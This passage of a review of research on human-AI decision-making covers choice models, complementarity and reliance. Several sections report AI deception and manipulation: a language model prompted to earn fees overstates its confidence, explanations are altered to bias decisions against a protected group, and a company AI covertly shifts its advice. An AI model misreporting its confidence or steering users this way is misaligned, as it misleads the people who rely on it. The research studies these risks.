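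The AI can't observe the person's engagement, so it estimates it from whether their decisions are right, much as a hidden Markov model estimates trust. It then compares the likely results of advising and staying silent over several future cases. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process. The only reward is for correct decisions. Unnecessary advice reduces that reward by leading to later mistakes, so the model doesn't need a separate penalty for annoying the user.

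Steyvers and Mayer simulated a person who was always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. On average, this person made the correct decision 86.6% of the time with the selective AI, 83.6% with an AI that always advised and 65.1% with no advice. The selective AI's advantage disappeared when the person was right in only 80% of familiar situations, because it was then best to advise every time.

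These results come only from simulations in which the person followed the same rule that the AI used for planning, and the AI's advice was always right. In the model, the AI's silence never reduces engagement, but Wolczynski and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that it can among people who don't consider themselves experts. They recommend adjusting how often an AI stays silent to suit the kind of user it has.

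*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested a related idea on people. A learned policy decided when to disclose the AI's advice, with a limit on how often it could do so. The paper reports that the policy helped more when people followed the advice.

### When an AI gains from being chosen

Most of these designs assume that the AI's stated confidence is accurate. But a developer who earns money each time someone delegates to its AI has a reason to make the AI overstate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this as a two-round game.

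In each round, a user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort she values at 0.5, or pay an AI agent a fee of 0.1 to try. The agent succeeds on 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones. It correctly identifies each task as easy or hard, then reports either high or low confidence. The user should delegate if the chance of success *p* satisfies *p* − 0.1 > 1 − 0.5, so her threshold is 0.6. If she knew which tasks were easy, she would delegate exactly those.

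The agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some agents are honest, and others are strategic and report whatever earns them the most. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how often a task is easy for them. The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, and updates her beliefs about both by Bayes' rule. She has to delegate to see whether the agent succeeds.

Arghal and colleagues look for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, and prove that honest reporting by every agent is never an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high-confidence report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. A strategic agent could then report high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

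How much an agent exaggerates in the first round depends on what it has to lose. Suppose one failure would cost it the second fee, and it gives the first round a weight of δ and the second 1 − δ. Bluffing on a hard task earns the first fee for certain but loses the second with probability 0.85. If the user delegates whenever confidence is high, bluffing every time is best when

δ > 0.85(1 − δ),

or when δ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs only some of the time. If the user trusts it so much that its reputation would survive a failure, it always bluffs. In some equilibria agents also understate their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks that fewer than half of agents are honest.

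The researchers tested only one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the agent. They gave it the true chance of success for each task, so false reports could not have come from misjudging its own ability. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and weights, it reported high confidence on 98.3% of easy tasks and 56.0% of hard ones. Where the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed 71.6% of the time. It seems to have underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how safe its reputation was.

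If half of all tasks are easy, a task that gets a high report from this model is easy with probability 0.983/(0.983 + 0.560), or 64%. The chance of success is then 59.6%, just below the user's threshold. A user who knew how the model reports would therefore do every task herself.

The same model also exaggerated its chances of being right on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate those chances itself. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and 19.2 points inside it. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 86.8% of the time outside the game and 74.0% inside it.

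Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who believed the model's reports in the simple game would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. She would recover less than a third of that loss if she knew how the model reports, because reports that mix easy and hard tasks lack the information she needs.

These experiments don't show that AI products exaggerate in this way. The prompt described the model as a strategic agent whose reports need not be true and instructed it to maximise its fees, and a formula stood in for the user. The prompt's wording also affected the results, and one version led to high reports on 86% of hard tasks. The results do show that a model can estimate its chances accurately and still report them misleadingly when it has an incentive to, so better calibration alone would not solve the problem.

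### Help and persuasion

A model of when people accept advice can be used to persuade them as easily as to help them decide accurately. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) demonstrated both uses in experiments with people. The researchers trained models of how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations, then used these models to alter the explanations. Explanations altered to increase accuracy significantly improved decisions in most tasks, while those altered to bias people against a protected group made their decisions significantly less fair. Participants generally did not notice anything wrong with the explanations.

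Greenwood and colleagues show that, even without malice, a firm that maximises use of its product can build a far worse delegate than one that minimises the user's losses. Suppose the right change to the base price is 0 or 1 for ordinary purchases, depending on the market, and −10 or 11 for urgent ones. The best machine specialises in urgent purchases and leaves a team loss of 0.125. The firm could instead build a machine that the shopper would use for everything, because it is slightly better than she is on urgent purchases, where her own loss is about 110. Any machine she would use for everything leaves a team loss of more than 45, though its usage figures would make it look more successful than the best machine.

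The objection is stronger against some uses of these models than others. Any way of presenting advice influences people, even showing every argument at once, and Li and colleagues' system made people follow wrong recommendations less often. But the researchers could verify this only because they knew the right answers. If a decision has no right answer, or nobody learns it for years, a user can't easily tell whether a system is helping or steering her.

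Li and colleagues propose protecting the systems against intruders, restricting access to data on how people respond, and monitoring decisions for unusual patterns. The first two measures guard against outsiders but not against an operator who profits when people accept the AI's advice more often. Independent monitors could detect such an operator by comparing people's decisions with and without the adaptive help. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust, and say that such systems should not misrepresent the AI's beliefs. They did not test whether the adaptive help still works once people know about it.

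A second AI that works for the user may not protect them, because the first AI can also adapt to the second one's advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's AI shifts its recommendation to counteract advice from a participant's personal AI. Participants see the shifted recommendation but do not learn that the company is shifting it.

When an agent misreports its confidence, changing how it earns money may work better than warning the user. In the game, a refund for failures would not stop an agent from bluffing in a single round, because it would still expect to earn 15% of the fee on a hard task. If it also had to pay a penalty *f* for each failure, it would expect to earn 0.15*c* − 0.85*f*, where *c* is the fee. Bluffing would become unprofitable once the penalty exceeded about 18% of the fee, while easy tasks would remain profitable.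 The user in the game cannot set such terms, but a hospital negotiating a contract for an AI might be able to.

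## How choice models differ from complementarity research

Developers who design an AI around a model of the user's choices usually hope for complementarity, which means that the person and the AI do better together than either would alone. Most researchers who study complementarity don't model the user's choices. In radiology, for example, researchers who build a choice model try to predict what a radiologist will do with the AI's finding on a given scan, whereas those studying complementarity test whether she and the AI together read more scans correctly than the better of the two does alone.

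| | Choice models | Complementarity research |
|---|---|---|
| **Data needed** | The cases, the AI's output and each person's choices | The accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the team |
| **Benchmark** | A simpler prediction, such as always guessing the most common choice | The better of the person and the AI |
| **Success** | Accurate predictions of new choices | Higher team accuracy than the benchmark |

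Complementarity research requires knowing which answers are right, but choice modelling doesn't. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, neither option was wrong, so team accuracy was undefined, but a model could still predict when analysts would follow the agent. Even when right answers exist, they can be hard to get. If a judge detains a defendant, for example, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) presents a method for comparing people, AI and the two together with few assumptions, using either experiments or observational data.

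Complementarity research doesn't need records of individual choices, because the average performance of the person, the AI and the team is enough to show whether the team beats both its members. But *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) argues that comparing average performance with and without AI can't show why a team does better. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property, so a team that beats both members by a tenth of a point counts the same as one that beats them by ten points. It also points out that a team can reach an answer that neither the person nor the AI proposed, which a model limited to accepting or rejecting the AI's answer can't represent.

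### Why neither result implies the other

Suppose a radiologist is right on 70% of scans and an AI on 80%, and their errors are unrelated. If she always accepts the AI's finding, a choice model can predict every decision she makes, even though the team is right on only 80% of scans, the same as the AI alone.

Researchers also can't infer how people behave from the fact that a team achieves complementarity. A cautious radiologist might adopt half of the AI's correct suggestions and none of its wrong ones when they contradict her own judgment. A trusting colleague might adopt all of the correct ones and 86% of the wrong ones. Both would reach a team accuracy of 82%, but the cautious radiologist would adopt 32% of the suggestions that contradict her and the colleague 95%.

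Researchers often calculate a ceiling for team accuracy by assuming perfect selection, where the team always uses the right answer if either member has it. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist and the AI are both wrong on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of scans, so the ceiling is 94%. If she sided with whoever was wrong every time they disagreed, team accuracy would be 56%. The ceiling doesn't measure which cases people select, so it can't show where between 56% and 94% a real radiologist would end up.

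The ceiling can also include gains that nobody could achieve. If a coin toss replaced the radiologist on a yes-or-no question, the ceiling would still be 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 90%, even though a coin provides no information about the scan.

People and AI often fail on the same cases, which limits the accuracy that choosing between them can achieve. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements on 3,957 questions about topics such as factual accuracy, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been unrelated, always choosing whichever was right would have given 87% accuracy, but it gave 78.0%.

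Shi and colleagues used confidence scores to choose automatically between human and AI answers in 260 combinations of dataset, score and type of human help. They picked the best selection rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which should make the method look more accurate than it is. The combined answers were still, on average, 0.3 points less accurate than the better single source. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how human and AI errors must be correlated for combining human and AI judgments to help, and finds that current models don't naturally meet these conditions in forecasting.

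### What the average experiment finds

The standard summary of this research is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Effects are measured in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Human-AI teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). On average, teams therefore fell short of complementarity, which Vaccaro et al. call "human-AI synergy".

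The team's performance depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the team did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and the same AI accuracy across different tasks.

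| | People alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifying birds** | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the human's and the AI's errors were unrelated, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have beaten the more accurate of the two by about 14 percentage points for birds and 15 for hotel reviews. Actual accuracy was nine points higher than the better of the two for birds and four points lower for hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

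The pattern could also arise without any difference in judgement. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams. Suppose a person adopts 40% of the AI's correct suggestions that contradict her and 10% of the wrong ones. If she is right 80% of the time and the AI 70%, team accuracy is 83%, higher than either alone. If she is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, team accuracy is 78%, lower than the AI's. A choice model would describe her the same way in both cases, but only the first would count as complementarity.

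The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since built *AutoAnalysis*, in which AI agents find the studies, extract the data and update the results. Its October 2026 run covered 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The −0.35 comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because the others didn't test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments, so it is not evidence that teams have become worse since 2024.

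*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design of the experiments makes these results too pessimistic. It found that only ten of the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions in which participants got feedback on the right answers. Where the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, teams tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone (*g* = 0.30). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31).

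Feedback may help people learn when an explanation is a sign of good advice. But the positive estimate comes from only 24 results, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.48, and no study varied only feedback. Seven of the ten papers with feedback reported only average performance, which hides any learning. Choice models that track behaviour from one case to the next, such as Li and colleagues' hidden Markov model, could show whether people were still improving when an experiment ended.

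### The same reliance with different accuracy

To predict team accuracy from people's choices, researchers need to know which suggestions people adopt as well as how many. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* with ten yes-or-no decisions and an AI that is right on seven of them. Someone who follows the AI seven times might follow all seven correct recommendations and override the three wrong ones, getting every decision right. She might instead follow all three wrong recommendations and override three correct ones, getting only four decisions right. A model that correctly predicts 70% reliance is therefore compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. If she couldn't tell good advice from bad, her expected accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

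The amount of reliance does limit how accurate a person can be. If an AI is right 90% of the time, a person has to follow more than 80% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it. The AI is wrong in only 10% of cases, so if she overrides it in more than 20%, more than half of her overrides introduce an error and she must do worse than the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time, she has to follow more than 40% of its recommendations to have any chance of beating it.

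Schoeffer and colleagues apply this analysis to an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which the AI was right in about 67% of cases. Participants overrode the AI when it was right in 10.0% of all cases and when it was wrong in 4.1%, for a total of 14.1%. Overriding the same number of cases at random would have corrected slightly more errors, about 4.6% of all cases.

A team can also beat the AI by luck. In the example with ten decisions, a person who picks at random which seven recommendations to follow has an 18.3% chance of getting more than seven answers right. A small experiment can therefore show an improvement over the AI even if participants cannot judge its advice.

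### Separating two kinds of loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* shows how to measure how much accuracy people lose by relying on the AI too much or too little, and how much by relying on it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, including the person's first answer and the AI's, and chooses between the two answers as well as that information allows.

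The radiologist from earlier is right on 70% of scans, and the AI is right on 80%. They disagree on 38 of every 100 scans. The AI is right on 24 of these and she is right on 14. Suppose she can also see whether a scan is blurred. When they disagree about a blurred scan, the AI is right 20 times and she is right 4 times. For clear scans, the AI is right 4 times and she is right 10 times.

A decision-maker who doesn't look at individual scans does best by always following the AI, which gives 80% accuracy. Guo and colleagues call this the rational baseline. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on blurred scans and the radiologist on clear ones, which gives 86% accuracy, the rational benchmark. This is below the 94% ceiling because even the ideal decision-maker can't know whether the AI or the radiologist is right about each scan.

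| How she settles disagreements | AI's answer adopted | Accuracy | Loss from reliance | Loss from discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the AI on blurred scans only** | 63% | 86% | 0 points | 0 points |
| **Always follows the AI** | 100% | 80% | 6 points | 0 points |
| **Follows the AI on 63%, chosen at random** | 63% | 76.3% | 0 points | 9.7 points |

To separate the losses, Guo and colleagues calculate how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to adopt the AI's answer as often as the real person does. Her shortfall from 86% is the reliance loss, and the real person's further shortfall is the discrimination loss. They then divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is six points here, so that they can compare experiments in which combining the person's and the AI's judgments could improve performance by different amounts.

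Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues with questions from the American law school admission test. Teams of people and the AI had outperformed either alone, but explanations had brought no further gain, and Bansal and colleagues suggested that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it too much but found that this reduced performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so lowering people's trust in it would not have helped much.

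In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the ideal decision-maker did only slightly better than the AI alone. No choice model or explanation could have produced much complementarity there, because people had little to add.

The main calculations assume that the ideal decision-maker can learn the right answer to each case from the data. This exaggerates how well anyone could do and so inflates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues report that a more conservative estimate supports the same conclusions.

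Guo and colleagues mention in a footnote that the framework can also be used with choice models, by calculating team performance from a model's predicted decisions instead of the recorded ones. A model that predicts how often people adopt the AI's answer is enough to estimate the reliance loss, but estimating the discrimination loss also requires predicting which answers they adopt.

### Counting the same evidence twice

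People may lose accuracy because they misunderstand how the AI's information relates to their own. Suppose one patient in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If the doctor flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient, using unrelated evidence, the chance rises to 83%. But if the AI only read the same test result as the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation in that case makes an error called correlation neglect.

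Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model what this error does to team performance. They split the benefit of an AI into two parts:

benefit = value of the AI's new information − loss from using it badly.

In their main model, a person estimates a quantity, such as the size of a tumour, and the loss is the squared error. The precision of a piece of information is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so better information has a higher precision. The overlap ω is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If she knows how precise each source is but treats them as independent, her expected loss is

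1/*T* + 2ω*s*/*T*²,

where *s* is the precision of the AI's information and *T* is the total precision of the AI's information, her own and what was known beforehand. The second term is the penalty for overlap. The table shows the expected losses when 60% of the AI's evidence is already known to the person, and both her own information and prior knowledge have a precision of 1.

| Expected loss | Weak AI (*s* = 0.2) | AI as good as the person (*s* = 1) | Better AI (*s* = 1.5) |
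|---|---|---|---|
| **Person alone** | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| **AI alone** | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| **Person with AI, neglecting overlap** | 0.504 | 0.467 | 0.433 |
| **Person with AI, allowing for overlap** | 0.492 | 0.444 | 0.397 |

The weak AI makes this person perform slightly worse, because it mostly repeats what she knows and she counts that information twice. The team beats both its members when the AI's precision is between 0.4 and about 1.21. Above that range, the AI does better alone. If more than 75% of the AI's evidence overlapped with hers, the team would not beat both members at any level of AI precision.

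Someone who allowed for the overlap would always do at least as well with the AI as either would alone. In this model, complementarity fails because of how people use the AI's information. But Amin and colleagues assume the error instead of estimating it from data, which a fitted choice model could do. The best version of Wang and colleagues' loan model, for instance, also combined the person's opinion and the AI's as if they were independent, but it discounted both first. A moderate discount would cancel part of the double counting, so the penalty for real people may be smaller than the table suggests.

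### When the AI is far more accurate

As AI improves, a person has fewer of its errors to correct and more correct answers to override by mistake. Suppose the radiologist is still right on 70% of scans but the AI is right on 95%. If their errors are unrelated, the AI correctly contradicts her on 28.5% of scans and wrongly contradicts her on 3.5%. Even if she rejected every wrong contradiction, she would have to accept about 88% of the correct ones to match the AI's accuracy.

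Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested a case where the AI was much more accurate than people. GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, answered 68.9% of questions correctly, while the majority answer from a group of people was correct on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy by only 0.4 points, to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that where an AI is already better at decisions with checkable answers, people have repeatedly made the results worse unless the collaboration was designed to prevent this.

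Amin and colleagues argue that AI alone will eventually outperform a human-AI team if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. In their model, however, the evidence an AI can access limits how good it can become. In the example above, the AI overtakes the team at a precision of 1.21. If the records and images available to it allowed a precision of at most 1.1, because the rest of the evidence comes from examining the patient, the team would stay ahead.

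In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues also list access to different information among the main reasons to expect complementarity, along with different goals and ways of reasoning. They criticise experiments that give untrained participants a task requiring expertise, since there is no reason to expect those participants to add anything. The case for continuing complementarity research is therefore strongest where people know things the AI can't observe, however well the AI performs on average.

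People may also be useful as a check because their mistakes differ from an AI's. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between human errors and a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Sonnet and Gemini. But this advantage was smaller among people who saw a model's suggestions. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet. This comparison doesn't establish that the suggestions caused the difference. The researchers also chose tasks that were difficult for AI, so the results don't show how much people could add on tasks where AI rarely fails.

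A very accurate AI can be a reason to stop or to continue work on choice models, as it can for complementarity research. If the AI is better than people at every kind of case, the most accurate policy is to let it decide everything, and there is no need to predict which cases people would decide themselves. Choices may also become too uniform to learn much from. If people adopt 97% of suggestions, a model that always predicts adoption is right 97% of the time, and researchers need a lot of data to learn about the other 3%.

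But people often make the final decision themselves for legal or ethical reasons, and then their choices determine how much a better AI improves that decision. If the radiologist adopted 34% of the correct suggestions that contradict her and 20% of the wrong ones, the average rates in *Beyond AI advice*, raising the AI's accuracy from 80% to 95% would raise the team's accuracy only from about 75% to 79%. The team would then be 16 points less accurate than the AI alone, up from 5.

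The real shortfall would probably be smaller, because people tend to follow more accurate AIs more often, as they did in the image experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. To estimate it, a hospital would need a choice model that predicts how reliance changes when the AI improves, and none of the models fitted so far has been shown to do this.

Dividing a task could preserve a role for people even when the AI is better at the task as a whole. The radiologist might take the patient's history while the AI measures the tumour. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain over the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22) could be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found better results where people and AI divided the work (*p* = 0.031), but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting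 for multiple comparisons. If people choose how to divide the task, the gain will also depend on whether they hand over the parts that the AI does better.
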